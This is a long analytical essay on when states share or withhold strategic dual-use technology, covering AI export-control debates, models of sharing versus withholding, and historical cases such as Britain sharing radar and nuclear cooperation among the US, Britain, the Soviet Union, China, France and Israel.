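# Why states have shared strategic dual-use technology, and what that means for AI

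## The claim that a state should never share, and how history can test it

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. A nuclear reactor can light a city or make plutonium for bombs, and the satellite signal that guides a delivery van can also guide a missile. A government whose country leads in such a technology has to decide how much of it to let others have. It can restrict the technology by keeping it secret, refusing export licences or denying service to foreigners, or share it by gift, sale, licence or open publication. Governments have done both, sometimes with the same technology a few years apart. Various governments have shared radar, nuclear reactors, satellite navigation, encryption, jet engines and armed drones when they could at least have tried to keep them to themselves.

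Artificial intelligence has again raised the question of how widely a state should share strategic dual-use technology. A few companies, most of them American, build the frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A model that repairs software can also find weaknesses in an enemy's software. One answer is that the United States should not share this technology at all. The strong form of this claim is that a state that leads in frontier AI best serves its own goals by withholding the technology from everyone, including its allies.

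The argument for never sharing starts from the value of a lead. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 memo *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) with the 20 to 30 year lead in military technology that the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the Gulf War. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had at least 20,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. If AI gives that large a military advantage, any gain by another state is a loss for the leader, and it is hard to think of a payment that would make up for it.

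Sharing also creates ways for the technology to leak. In *The AI Export Dilemma*, Winter-Levy (2024) describes the worry that governments hosting data centres abroad have physical access to machines that hold model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. A host government could steal the weights or, with a breakthrough in sight, seize the building, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Each additional state at the frontier is also another competitor with a reason to skimp on safety testing. This reasoning applies to allies as well as rivals, because allies also have spies in their ministries and can also join a race.

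### Who would withhold what, and from whom

Even so, it is hard to find anyone who holds the strong form. Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, mapped the American debate in December 2024, a few weeks before Donald Trump returned to office. After dozens of interviews with officials, companies and academics, he sorted the participants by whether their strategy was control, diffusion or leverage.

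Supporters of control would share advanced chips, large computing clusters and the weights of frontier models only within a small group of states. The group would certainly include Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, probably Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, and perhaps other advanced democracies. It would exclude India, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Japan and the Netherlands would be included partly because a state that cannot make its best chips without their machines is in a poor position to cut them off.

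Supporters of diffusion want to export American AI fast, so that foreign customers build on it before Chinese firms arrive. The investor Marc Andreessen and the company Meta argued for this with models in 2024, and American chipmakers resisted wider controls on hardware. Supporters of leverage would grant access in return for concessions. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI wanted those concessions to improve AI security: incident reports, well-guarded weights, and checks on who rents large amounts of computing power. Others would ask for distance from Huawei or votes at the United Nations. Winter-Levy thought the Biden administration had drifted towards leverage. He calls his groupings crude, and many people fit more than one, for instance by backing controls on chips but opposing them on software.

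Aschenbrenner, the clearest advocate of control, wants an alliance of democracies, not the United States alone, to hold a lead in AI of about two years over its adversaries. His model is the bargain over nuclear energy, in which the United States offered help with peaceful uses in return for a promise not to build weapons. Once the race is clearly won, he would also offer China a deal that included non-interference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits. In another chapter, *The Project*, he expects private companies to develop civilian uses after the dangerous period, much as Boeing turned its work on military bombers into the 707 airliner. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, holds a related view. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes him on spreading AI's benefits to "a wider and wider group of countries" that support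 a democratic coalition. Both writers argue for withholding AI from rivals, and Aschenbrenner would do so only temporarily.

A narrower claim is that a state should withhold only the most dangerous parts. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the technology founder Alexandr Wang, comes closest to it. Its nonproliferation pillar is aimed at "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Rival great powers fall under another pillar, deterrence, in which each side threatens to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider it implausible to keep AI secrets from a superpower, and say the effort could take years and would drive out the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. They advise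 superpowers against trying to be the only state with capable AI. Their rule for dual-use technology in general is that it should spread widely if it favours the defender, but not if it makes catastrophic attacks easier.

Hendrycks and colleagues still oppose selling chips to adversaries, and their own example of smuggling is a Singapore facility that reroutes its chips to China, so in practice the pillar restricts a great power too. They also oppose the proposal closest to the strong claim, a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which was put forward by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress. They argue that China could watch the site by satellite and would have strong reason to attack it before the project succeeded. Even a state with a monopoly on building superintelligence could let its allies use it. The US government came closer to the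 strong claim for eighteen days in June 2026, when, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals from two of the company's models.

### What a state shares, and what makes a restriction hold

The term "dual-use" cannot settle whether a state should share a technology, because that depends on who will use it and for what. Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* that people sometimes draw the line between peaceful and military uses and sometimes between friendly and hostile military users. Imaging satellites help to verify arms control treaties, which reassures everyone, but they also make weapons more accurate, which looks good or bad depending on whose weapons they are. Some security experts apply the term to anything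 that might one day have a military use, which many scientists and entrepreneurs reject as hypothetical.

An export control is a legal rule that requires government permission to send goods, software or knowledge abroad or to foreign persons. For example, the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a licence requirement that covered export, re-export, transfer within a country, and transfer to any foreign person, including the company's own employees.

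What a state shares matters as much as who receives it. With jet engines, for example, a state can sell the engine itself, a finished product that wears out and needs spare parts. It can provide a service by flying the customer's cargo in its own aircraft, and stop whenever it likes. It can hand over the design. Or it can send engineers to teach the know-how, after which the customer may no longer need the state. AI chips are products, and a model that runs on its developer's own servers is a service, because the developer can revoke access. Model weights don't fit neatly into one category. Whoever holds them can run the model at once, as with a product, but copying them costs almost nothing, as with a design. Hendrycks and colleagues add that the holder can remove the safeguards and that nobody can undo a public release. Export law developed around transfers of technology, so Bloomberg Government's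 *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) treats the June 2026 order, which covered mere use of a model, as new.

Know-how usually includes tacit knowledge, which people pass on through practice and personal contact rather than documents. Gallagher and colleagues treat it as a separate barrier, because a country takes longer to build its own version when the skills and facilities are harder to acquire, whatever materials it can buy. How well this barrier protects AI is disputed. Aschenbrenner grants that large training runs take hands-on skill, but he thinks Chinese teams already have it, and that the algorithmic recipe they lack could be explained in a one-hour call. If he is right, the American lead depends far more on secrecy than on skill.

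Lead time is how long a state keeps a capability before others obtain an equivalent, and it can be shorter than the leading state expects. Vermeer (2024) notes in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that some American policymakers expected to hold a monopoly on nuclear weapons indefinitely, but the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

Alternative supply is an equivalent that the recipient could build itself or get from another country. Export law calls supply from another country "foreign availability". If a customer can buy elsewhere, a seller that refuses loses the business and denies the customer little. In late 2024 Winter-Levy doubted that China would soon fill the gap in advanced chips, since it made too few for its own needs, but he warned that this might not last. Saudi Arabia, which faced American limits, was already doing more business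 with Chinese AI firms. Alternative supply also depends on what the technology is made of. Gallagher and colleagues see chokepoints in hardware that relies on a few scarce materials or components, but they expect that attempts to deny access to something made almost entirely of software will fail.

### What would count for and against the claim

One clear counterexample would refute the strong claim that a state should never share. It would be a case where a state could have withheld a technology, shared it for its own security, and ended up better off, judged by its own goals.

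Lifting a ban on software that anyone can already download may be wise, but it is not a counterexample, because the government gives up nothing. If a government shares because exporters lobbied for it and the result happens to be good, we learn little about strategy. "By its own goals" means the goals its officials had at the time, not the goals later readers would prefer. "Better off" means better off than if the state had withheld the technology, so what it got in return must outweigh the lead it gave up.

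Evidence for the claim would be cases where sharing armed an enemy or lost a lead the state could have kept. These cases, too, must be compared with what would have happened without sharing. If the enemy would have had the same weapon two years later anyway, sharing gave it a two-year head start, which may matter a great deal or very little. Restriction must be judged by the same comparison. Gallagher and colleagues reviewed American controls since the Second World War and found that, after the Cold War, attempts to deny technology to determined proliferators slowed them but rarely stopped them. A supporter of diffusion will read that as failure, while someone who thinks a few months of lead could decide a war will count the delay as success.

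The weaker claims need different evidence. A case in which arming an ally worked out well refutes "never share" but not "never share with rivals." Only a case in which sharing with a rival made the giver safer counts against both. "Withhold the most dangerous parts" is harder to refute, and the relevant cases are those in which a government tried to share only the harmless part of a technology.

Defenders of the claim can always answer a counterexample by saying that AI is different. The disagreement then depends on how quickly AI will change the world. Winter-Levy reports that supporters of control often expect sudden breakthroughs that leave everyone else far behind, while supporters of diffusion compare AI to electricity, whose effects took decades and went to the countries that adopted it widely. If supporters of control are right, the stakes in most past cases were too low to teach much,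 and nuclear weapons are the main exception. But governments made some of their most deliberate decisions to share with nuclear technology, and Aschenbrenner himself calls the nuclear bargain the only path that has been shown to work. Anyone who shares his forecast should therefore give the nuclear cases more weight than the others.

### Which cases, and how far to trust them

The well-documented cases of governments sharing technology differ in useful ways. Radar went to an ally. Nuclear reactors went to dozens of countries in return for promises, satellite navigation is a service that the owner can degrade, and jet engines and drones were shared largely under commercial pressure. British bans on exporting textile machinery and American limits on encryption also belong in the set, because they show what governments did once a restriction had stopped working. Vermeer chose his analogues for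 AI (nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering) partly because influential people were already invoking them and partly because they differ from one another. He concluded that none is a perfect match.

The choice of historical cases affects what they can show. Gallagher and colleagues give an example from their own work. They plotted five technologies by whether controls were feasible and whether they were desirable, and none fell into the "neither" corner, because they had picked technologies that somebody already wanted to control or that still had chokepoints. Similarly, states share when they expect to gain, so a run of good outcomes may reflect careful choice of partner and moment. It cannot show that sharing would have gone well where governments refused. Technologies that a state successfully kept secret hardly appear among the cases. The cases can therefore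 refute "never share", but they are a poor guide to how often secrecy works.

Memory is biased the other way, toward failures. When a shared technology turns up in an enemy's hands, there are hearings, memoirs and books. When an ally stays loyal, or a country with a reactor never builds a bomb, there is no event to write about. Nobody knows how far these biases offset each other, so a close look at a few cases is more useful than a tally of successes and failures. Some of those cases will be both. Vermeer writes that Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that spread civilian nuclear technology, probably accelerated the spread of weapons while producing much of the system that now restrains it.

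The most serious limit of testing the claim with history is that we can't observe what would have happened without sharing, for example if reactors had been kept at home in the 1950s. The best substitute is to compare when a country that received help built the technology with when another built it without help. If the second country succeeded soon after the first, sharing gave away little lead time. Where no country built it without help, any conclusion about what sharing caused rests on what officials and rivals believed at the time, and deserves less confidence.

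## When sharing pays: the calculation a state faces

Five quantities are enough for a first comparison between sharing a technology and withholding it:

- **B** is what the state gains by sharing: a stronger ally, a promise of restraint, or revenue.
- **L** is what it loses if it refuses and the recipient turns to another supplier. It includes the sale and any influence that comes with being the supplier.
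- **H** is the harm to the state if the recipient misuses the technology or lets it leak.
- **p** is the chance of that harm once the recipient has the technology.
- **q** is the chance that the recipient would get an equivalent anyway.

A state that shares gains B and accepts an expected harm of pH. A state that refuses does not escape the danger entirely, because with probability q the recipient finds an equivalent elsewhere. The state then loses L and faces the same pH. Subtracting the second outcome from the first shows that sharing pays when

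B + qL > (1 − q)pH

The factor (1 − q) is there because only harm that sharing adds should count.

In an invented example, B = 10, L = 20 and H = 200 in arbitrary units, and p = 0.2, so the expected harm is 40. If q is 0.2, the left side is 14 and the right side is 32, and the state should restrict. If q is 0.8, the left side is 26 and the right side is 8, and it should share. The two sides are equal at q = 0.5. Sharing is the better choice when q exceeds (pH − B) / (pH + L).

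If H rises to 10,000 and the other values stay the same, sharing is worthwhile only if q is above about 0.985. A state should then share if the chance that a rival will build the technology is 99%, but not if it is 98%, and no intelligence agency can estimate that chance precisely enough to tell the two apart.

The claim that a state should never share is true only if the right side is larger for every possible recipient. That requires both very large harm and scarce alternative supply, although the larger the harm, the more alternative supply there can be. However large the harm, the right side shrinks to nothing as q approaches 1, and even at q = 0, sharing pays whenever B exceeds pH, as it may with a loyal ally. The claim also requires p to stay high. If the state could cut p from 20% to 0.4%, for instance by sharing through a service it can switch off, the threshold would fall back to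 0.5 even with H at 10,000.

Refusing to share usually only delays a rival, so q depends on the period in question. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this for the release of AI model weights, assuming that each group without the model has a constant chance per unit of time of finding a substitute. At the paper's illustrative rate for capable adversaries, the average wait is a little over a year, which implies a q of about 61% after one year and 94% after three. Supporters of control who expect sudden breakthroughs are concerned with a shorter period, so they should use a much lower q than supporters of diffusion, even if both agree on all the facts about the rival's laboratories.

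Commey also points out a harm from withholding that L leaves out. Withholding delays only those who have no other route to the technology. A foreign intelligence service may steal or copy a model, while a small organisation defending its own network waits. Restriction therefore gives adversaries a head start if they find substitutes faster than defenders do. But release also gives the model to petty criminals who would never have found a substitute. In Commey's calculations, some form of open release or controlled access can come out best depending on the inputs, and how often each does so changes a great deal with the assumed ranges.

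### Allies, rivals and the gap between them

The same technology can add to B or H, depending on who receives it. A radar set, for example, would add to B in London but to H in Moscow. The political scientists Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield explained why in 1993 with the idea of security externalities, which are effects of trade on a whole country's security that the importer and exporter have no reason to consider. Trade makes both partners richer and frees resources that their governments can spend on arms. Trade with a rival therefore reduces a state's security. Trade with an ally adds to it, because the ally is likely to use its new strength on that state's side.

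The theory predicts that allies trade more with each other. Long (2003), in *Defense Pacts and International Trade*, notes that earlier tests of this prediction gave inconsistent results. The logic may fit weapons technology better than trade as a whole. Matthew Kroenig, for example, found that a shared enemy made one state more likely to help another build nuclear bombs.

Even enemies at war do not stop all trade. Britain traded with its enemies in the First World War until October 1918, and when the war began it restricted only 20% of the goods whose export to the enemy it eventually banned. In *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies*, Grinberg (2021) explains that states weigh the revenue from each product against its military benefit to the enemy. Some goods take so long to turn into military strength that the war may end first. Neutral shipping also affected the calculation.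 Once states accepted that neutral ships could carry enemy goods, a country that cut off trade lost income while neutrals took over the business, so q and L were both high.

The gap between the two countries matters too. *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) models a technology leader and a laggard that might come into conflict. Each country divides its resources between arms and consumer goods. If peace holds, each keeps its own goods. If it breaks down, the two countries split all the goods in proportion to their arms. A better dual-use technology makes a country more productive at making both arms and consumer goods. Before either side arms, the leader decides whether to offer its technology.

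A very backward laggard spends everything on arms, because it has much to take and little to lose. Better technology only lets it produce more arms, which lowers the leader's payoff. If conflict is certain, the laggard also starts to produce consumer goods once it is about a third as productive as the leader, and further improvements then raise the leader's payoff. If conflict is certain and the laggard can absorb the technology perfectly, the model's equations imply that the leader should share nothing with a laggard less than an eighth as productive as itself and share fully with one above that threshold. The threshold is lower when peace is more likely and higher when the laggard struggles to absorb the technology. Camacho and colleagues call the position of countries below it a "low-technology trap".

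In this model, the leader gains from sharing because a richer laggard has more to lose in a war or a settlement. Most governments would give a different reason for sharing. The evidence is also indirect. Camacho and colleagues study patents filed across borders from 1995 to 2018, using sanctions as a sign of conflict. They find that fewer patents flow from leaders to laggards when relations are bad, the gap is wide and the laggard has little capacity to absorb technology. This fits their theory, but companies file patents abroad for commercial reasons, and the data do not separate dual-use technology from other technology.

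### Sharing with a rival in return for restraint

A leader might also share with a rival to persuade it to leave a dangerous race. No world government would enforce such a bargain, so supporters of restriction have good reason to doubt that it would hold. Stafford and Trager (2022) work out when both sides would keep to it anyway in *The IAEA Solution*, a draft published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and helps countries with civilian nuclear technology.

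The model has two states, one of which starts with more knowledge of AI. In each round, each state chooses whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that hurts both states. Every discovery at the frontier has a fixed chance of being "transformative AI", which ends the race. The winner then gains a benefit in every later round, and the loser suffers a loss. Until then, the states split the value of whatever both know, while the leader keeps the full value of what it alone knows. At the end of each round, the leader can share any amount of its extra knowledge. The laggard can use this knowledge without risking an accident because the leader has already tested it.

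Without a deal, both states race, though a laggard may drop out if it falls far behind. Under the deal, the laggard does no research, and the leader shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader does not share the final discovery. If it fails to share before then, or if the laggard does any research, the deal ends for good and both states go back to acting as they would without a deal. The leader gains because it is sure to win. The laggard gets a steady supply of useful knowledge without paying for research, and both have fewer accidents.

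If ordinary AI advances are worth little, such a deal is easiest when the laggard is far behind, because a state far enough behind either accepts the deal or gives up without one. If ordinary advances are worth more, the laggard will keep researching however far behind it is, and the deal can fail because the gap is too small or too large. In one example, the deal works only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. A laggard one discovery behind would rather try to overtake, and if the gap is three or more, the leader would rather stop sharing because it expects to win anyway. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

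Higher stakes can make the deal easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager reduce the harm from losing in the same example from 4 to 1, no deal is possible, whatever the gap between the two states. The laggard would accept a deal however far behind it was, but the leader has too little to fear from a race to offer one. This counts against the argument that AI is too important to share. In the model, a leader that fears losing more has more reason to share in return for its rival staying out of the race, provided the rival is close enough to be a threat.

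The leader could offer money instead, and in some cases that works better. But if the laggard stops researching and receives only cash, the gap grows with every discovery until the laggard is too far behind to threaten a race and the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and starts racing earlier, the leader foresees that, and the deal can collapse before it begins. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem by keeping the laggard close enough to resume racing. Supporters of control would dislike this, since the leader keeps its promise only because it has given up the chance to pull further ahead.

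The deal fails if ordinary AI advances are so valuable that no gap is acceptable to both sides. It can also fail if the laggard can research in secret, because the laggard may be tempted to take the leader's knowledge and race as well, and a leader that expects this will not share. Stafford and Trager find that a deal can survive even when the leader cannot observe the laggard's research at all, for instance when transformative AI is far away or accidents would be very damaging. A deal can also survive when the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, if the leader shares on a fixed schedule. But if bad luck leaves the leader with nothing new to share, the laggard can't tell this from cheating.

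The model's assumptions also weaken it. It has only two players, who agree on what counts as one unit of knowledge, and neither can attack or sabotage the other. More importantly for the inequality, the laggard is dangerous only because it might do research. The model leaves out terrorists, leaks, and recipients that use shared knowledge for something worse than the giver intended, so it omits much of what p and H measure. Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states renounced nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. They draw no firm policy conclusions from the model or the treaty, and they expect that real deals would often need a way to detect large-scale cheating.

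Rivals may sometimes hold back without being offered anything in return. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop a technology, and both face a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, it is no longer stable for both to race at full speed, but a strategy of slowing down is stable. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen, and an offer to share would probably make the most difference there. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for longer, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. They think the model's results might also apply to the United States and China.

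A state could also keep the technology and share the winnings. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which racing is rational even at the risk of extinction, because the winner takes nearly everything. Promising the loser a large enough share of the prize removes the incentive to race. As with cash payments, the difficulty is that somebody has to make the winner pay after it has won.

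### What the inequality leaves out

States rarely deal with just one recipient. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking a technology. If the state shares it with thirty countries, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is about 45%. Each decision to share also affects later ones, because a country that has the technology can pass it on, which raises q for everyone else. In *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, Alekseev and Lin (2025) model a US-China conflict and estimate that shipping goods through third countries halves the effect of trade restrictions. American export policy becomes much more powerful when US allies adopt it too.

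Alekseev and Lin also show that a state can tax exports instead of selling freely or refusing to sell. In their example, for each dollar China spends on American chips, roughly 20 cents' worth might end up with the Chinese military, while roughly 10 cents' worth returns to American buyers inside imported electronics. The best tax is high when the military share is large, and lower when China can easily make its own chips. They regard a complete ban as a second-best policy for a government that would want a very high tax but has no more precise policy available.

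The inequality also leaves out that withholding is easier to reverse than sharing. A state that withholds a design this year can share it next year, but it can't take back a design it has already shared. In the first set of invented numbers, with q at 0.6, sharing is worth 6 more than withholding. Suppose that in a year the state will learn whether the true value of p is 0.05 or 0.35, each equally likely. If it waits, it can share only in the good case, where sharing is worth 18. Waiting is therefore worth 9 on average, so the state should wait unless it would lose more than 3 from a year's delay. The advantage of waiting mostly disappears if the state can share now and revoke access later.

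As a state's lead shrinks and q rises, refusing to share prevents less harm, but B also falls, because nobody will promise much for something they can soon get elsewhere. A state that wants concessions in return for its technology therefore has to ask for them while it is still ahead. During the Cold War, the United States used export controls mainly to preserve its lead time over the Soviet Union. Phenomenal World's *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America*, which discusses a history of these controls by Mario Daniels and John Krige, describes how market share became more important in the 1980s as foreign competition in semiconductors grew. The hope was that profits would pay for new inventions. If that is right, revenue from sharing an old technology helps to build the next lead. Refusal can also shorten a lead directly, because a customer that can't buy has more reason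 to build its own.

Finally, exporters receive much of B, while the public bears most of H. In Commey's model, a laboratory may count only a fraction of the harm its AI model causes. With the first set of invented numbers and q at 0.3, sharing makes the country worse off by 12. But a company that receives all the gains and counts a tenth of the harm would see a profit of about 13, and would lobby for a licence. The sums can be large. According to a report cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), American export restrictions were expected to cut Nvidia's sales by $8 billion in a single quarter. Officials, on the other hand, can be too restrictive if they will be blamed for a leak but get no credit for a sale that goes well.

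It is uncertain how much these interests distort policy. Grinberg concludes that domestic pressure played only a marginal role in wartime trade decisions. But in peacetime the danger is less obvious and exporters may have more influence, so the wartime record gives little reassurance that they won't distort decisions about selling jet engines or chips.

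## Sharing to strengthen an ally: radar, nuclear weapons and submarine reactors

Britain's decision to share its radar secrets with the United States is one of the best-known decisions to share a military secret, and exporters had almost no part in it. Henry Tizard, a British scientist who had helped to create Britain's radar defences, proposed the idea in early 1940, when the United States was still neutral. British factories were overstretched, and Tizard wanted American ones to make what British laboratories had invented. Winston Churchill and the radar pioneer Robert Watson-Watt disagreed, according to Bournemouth University's *The Tizzard Mission*. Brittain (1985), in *The magnetron and the beginnings of the microwave age*, writes that the British feared German intelligence would get hold of the design.

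Tizard arranged for a colleague, A. V. Hill, to explore the idea in Washington, and Hill reported back optimistically. By July France had fallen, the Battle of Britain had begun, and the proposal looked much more attractive. A team of seven under Tizard was in Washington by 12 September, with blueprints, prototypes and a device called the cavity magnetron.

Radar sends out pulses of radio waves and times the echoes. An antenna small enough for an aircraft can form a narrow beam only with wavelengths of about ten centimetres or less. Ordinary vacuum tubes produced little power at those wavelengths because the voltage reversed before electrons could cross the tube. Smaller tubes shortened the crossing but couldn't handle much power.

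John Randall and Harry Boot, physicists at the University of Birmingham, got round this by drilling six cavities into a copper block, around a central electrode that gives off electrons. In this device, the cavity magnetron, a magnet bends the electrons' paths so that they swirl past the mouths of the cavities and make the charge in them oscillate, much as blowing across the neck of a bottle makes a note. The size of the cavities sets the wavelength. In its first successful test, on 21 February 1940, the magnetron produced about 400 watts at a wavelength of 9.8 centimetres. By May a radar set with a magnetron had detected a submarine's periscope seven miles away.

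The magnetron that the mission showed at Bell Telephone Laboratories on 6 October produced 10-kilowatt pulses at a wavelength of 10 centimetres. According to Brittain, the tubes that American engineers planned to use in their Mark I radar had about a fifth of its power and a quarter of its frequency. Bell's engineers copied the magnetron within weeks. Brittain says several copies were ready by mid-November, while Bournemouth University dates the first thirty to October.

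The Americans then set up the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which employed more than 4,000 people at its peak, according to MIT News' *How the Tizard Mission paved the way for research at MIT*. Its staff built magnetrons into more than 100 radar systems. American and British aircraft were carrying portable radar by early 1941, according to Evanson's *The Tizard Mission*. American factories had made over a million magnetrons by the end of the war.

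Britain's lead was probably shorter than it seemed in 1940. An American, Albert Hull of General Electric, had invented the original magnetron in 1916, and researchers in at least twelve countries had studied it before Boot and Randall began. In 1940 Soviet engineers published a design with cavities in a copper block that produced up to 300 watts. The US Army had given up on using magnetrons to detect aircraft in 1936 because they were too weak. Somebody in America would probably have built a powerful enough one within a few years, but Britain could not wait that long. Germany got a cavity magnetron in February 1943 from a British bomber that came down near Rotterdam, not from an American laboratory.

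Sharing radar cost Britain commercially. The United States spent more than two billion dollars on radar during the war, and afterwards it had the factories, engineers and laboratories. An American company, Raytheon, turned the magnetron into the microwave oven. But Britain could not have served the commercial market in 1940, when, according to Evanson, it could not exploit even the military potential of its own research.

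Much of the praise for the mission comes from anniversary speeches, and nobody can test Brittain's claim that radar gave the Allies "a decisive technical lead". American industry would have turned to radar after Pearl Harbor anyway. But sharing got Britain mass production of its best radar many months earlier than it otherwise could have, when it badly needed it, and Britain lost mainly trade. It could have withheld the magnetron, but sharing it was right by the goals its officials had in 1940, so it is false that a state should never share.

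### Britain and the American bomb

Britain and the United States then tried both policies with nuclear weapons. Under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, they pooled their work on the atomic bomb, and about twenty British scientists went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed it. Churchill accepted that Britain would have no claim to postwar industrial benefits beyond what the American president thought fair.

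In August 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which made it a crime to give nuclear weapons information to any foreign country, including Britain. Few members of Congress knew about the Quebec Agreement, but Congress did know that a Soviet defector in Canada had exposed a spy ring and that British police had arrested one of its sources, the physicist Alan Nunn May. A worse case in 1950 showed that sharing with an ally could do real harm. Klaus Fuchs, who had come to Los Alamos with the British mission, confessed to passing the design of the plutonium bomb to Moscow. Historians often estimate that he saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

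The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb, and tested it off the coast of Australia in October 1952. The cut-off made this slower and more expensive, because Britain had to design its own reactors and its own plant for separating plutonium. But the law came too late to stop the leak that had helped the Soviet Union, which tested a bomb in 1949.

The best argument for the McMahon Act is that it protected later American work from Fuchs. He went home to Britain in 1946 and, with cooperation ended, could learn little about that work, including the hydrogen bomb design that succeeded in the early 1950s. But the Act also gave Britain another reason to build a bomb, since British officials hoped that having one would persuade the United States to help again.

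After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and Britain tested a hydrogen bomb the following month, Congress changed the law to let the United States share weapon designs with allies that had made "substantial progress" on their own. An ally therefore had to build nuclear weapons before it could get help with them, which conflicted with the US goal of limiting the number of nuclear states.

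Under the Mutual Defence Agreement of July 1958, the United States gave Britain warhead designs and sold it a complete submarine reactor, which went into HMS Dreadnought. Britain later sent plutonium to the United States in exchange for enriched uranium and tritium. At Nassau in December 1962, President Kennedy agreed to sell Britain Polaris missiles, which it fitted with its own warheads and carried on its own submarines. Britain promised to assign the force to NATO except when its supreme national interests were at stake. The US Navy also gained a base for its own Polaris submarines at Holy Loch in Scotland.

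Leaks continued, and in 1961 British police broke up a Soviet spy ring that had taken secrets from the naval base at Portland, including material on Dreadnought. Washington kept the agreement going, and Britain's reliance on American missiles gave it leverage that it had lacked when Britain was building alone. The twelve years of refusal had given new designs some protection, but they had also led to a duplicate weapons programme inside the alliance, and the United States ended up giving Britain much of the help it had refused.

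### Soviet help to China and French help to Israel

An alliance can end while the technology shared under it is still useful. In October 1957 the Soviet Union signed an accord to help China with modern weapons, including a prototype atomic bomb. Soviet specialists helped with a plant to enrich uranium and another to produce plutonium, and a bomb can be made from either material.

In his 2010 book *Exporting the Bomb*, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig explains Soviet nuclear help to China as support for an alliance against the United States. Leon Sigal, reviewing the book in *Pacific Affairs*, notes that Kroenig also calls the help grudging, and links it to Chinese complaints that Moscow had done too little for Beijing in the 1958 Taiwan crisis.

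Relations soured quickly, and in June 1959 Moscow told Beijing that it would not send the prototype. In the summer of 1960 it withdrew its specialists. China finished the work alone and exploded a uranium bomb in October 1964. Its scientists had code-named the device 596, after the year and month of the Soviet refusal. By the late 1960s, George Michael writes in a review for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, the Soviet leadership was considering an attack on China's arsenal.

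China would probably have built a bomb without Soviet help, but later. Moscow gave that help to strengthen an alliance that was nearly over, and when it stopped halfway, it angered China and did not get the plants or the training back. In the earlier inequality, B was short-lived, and p has to include the chance that an ally becomes an enemy.

The harm from France's nuclear help to Israel fell mainly on others. Kroenig said in a 2010 talk on his book that France gave Israel sensitive nuclear assistance, meaning help that bears directly on making a bomb, from 1959 to 1965, and that Israel had probably built its first weapon by 1967. France was fighting a rebellion in Algeria that Egypt supported, and a nuclear-armed Israel would limit what Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, could do.

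The United States turned down Israel's own requests and tried to stop the French. The Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, a summary of a seminar with Kroenig, cites a 1963 American intelligence estimate that a regional clash could grow into one between the superpowers. Sigal thinks the American effort was weaker than Kroenig suggests. Kennedy threatened to reconsider his support for Israel unless he could verify that the reactor at Dimona was peaceful. He then settled for occasional one-day visits under Israeli control, which missed the underground plutonium extraction plant.

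France suffered little visible harm, but it did not gain for long. Algeria's independence in 1962 removed France's main reason for helping while the help was still under way, and in 1967 France stopped selling arms to Israel. Most of the danger fell on the countries of the region and on the United States, which would have had to manage any crisis. A state that counts only the part of H that falls on itself will share more than its allies would like.

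### Why states give nuclear help

In *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) studied sensitive nuclear assistance from 1951 to 2000. He defined this as help with weapon design, supplies of weapons-grade material, or plants to enrich uranium or separate plutonium. For each year, he paired the states able to give such help with potential recipients and tested which features of a pair made a transfer more likely.

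He found that a state is less likely to help the more powerful it is relative to the recipient. By power he means the ability to send an army into the other country. A state with that ability has more to lose by helping, because it can't easily invade or threaten a country that has the bomb. Help is also more likely between states with a common enemy, and less likely from a state that depends on a superpower for protection, because superpowers press their clients not to share. Argentina, for example, considered selling Libya plutonium technology in 1985 but dropped the deal under American pressure. Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008) adds that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to help, while money seemed to matter little.

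Kroenig's logic implies that helping an ally get nuclear weapons strengthens the ally but weakens the alliance, because an ally with its own bomb needs its protector less. This would explain why the United States stopped sharing nuclear weapons technology with Britain in 1946, but not why it resumed in 1958.

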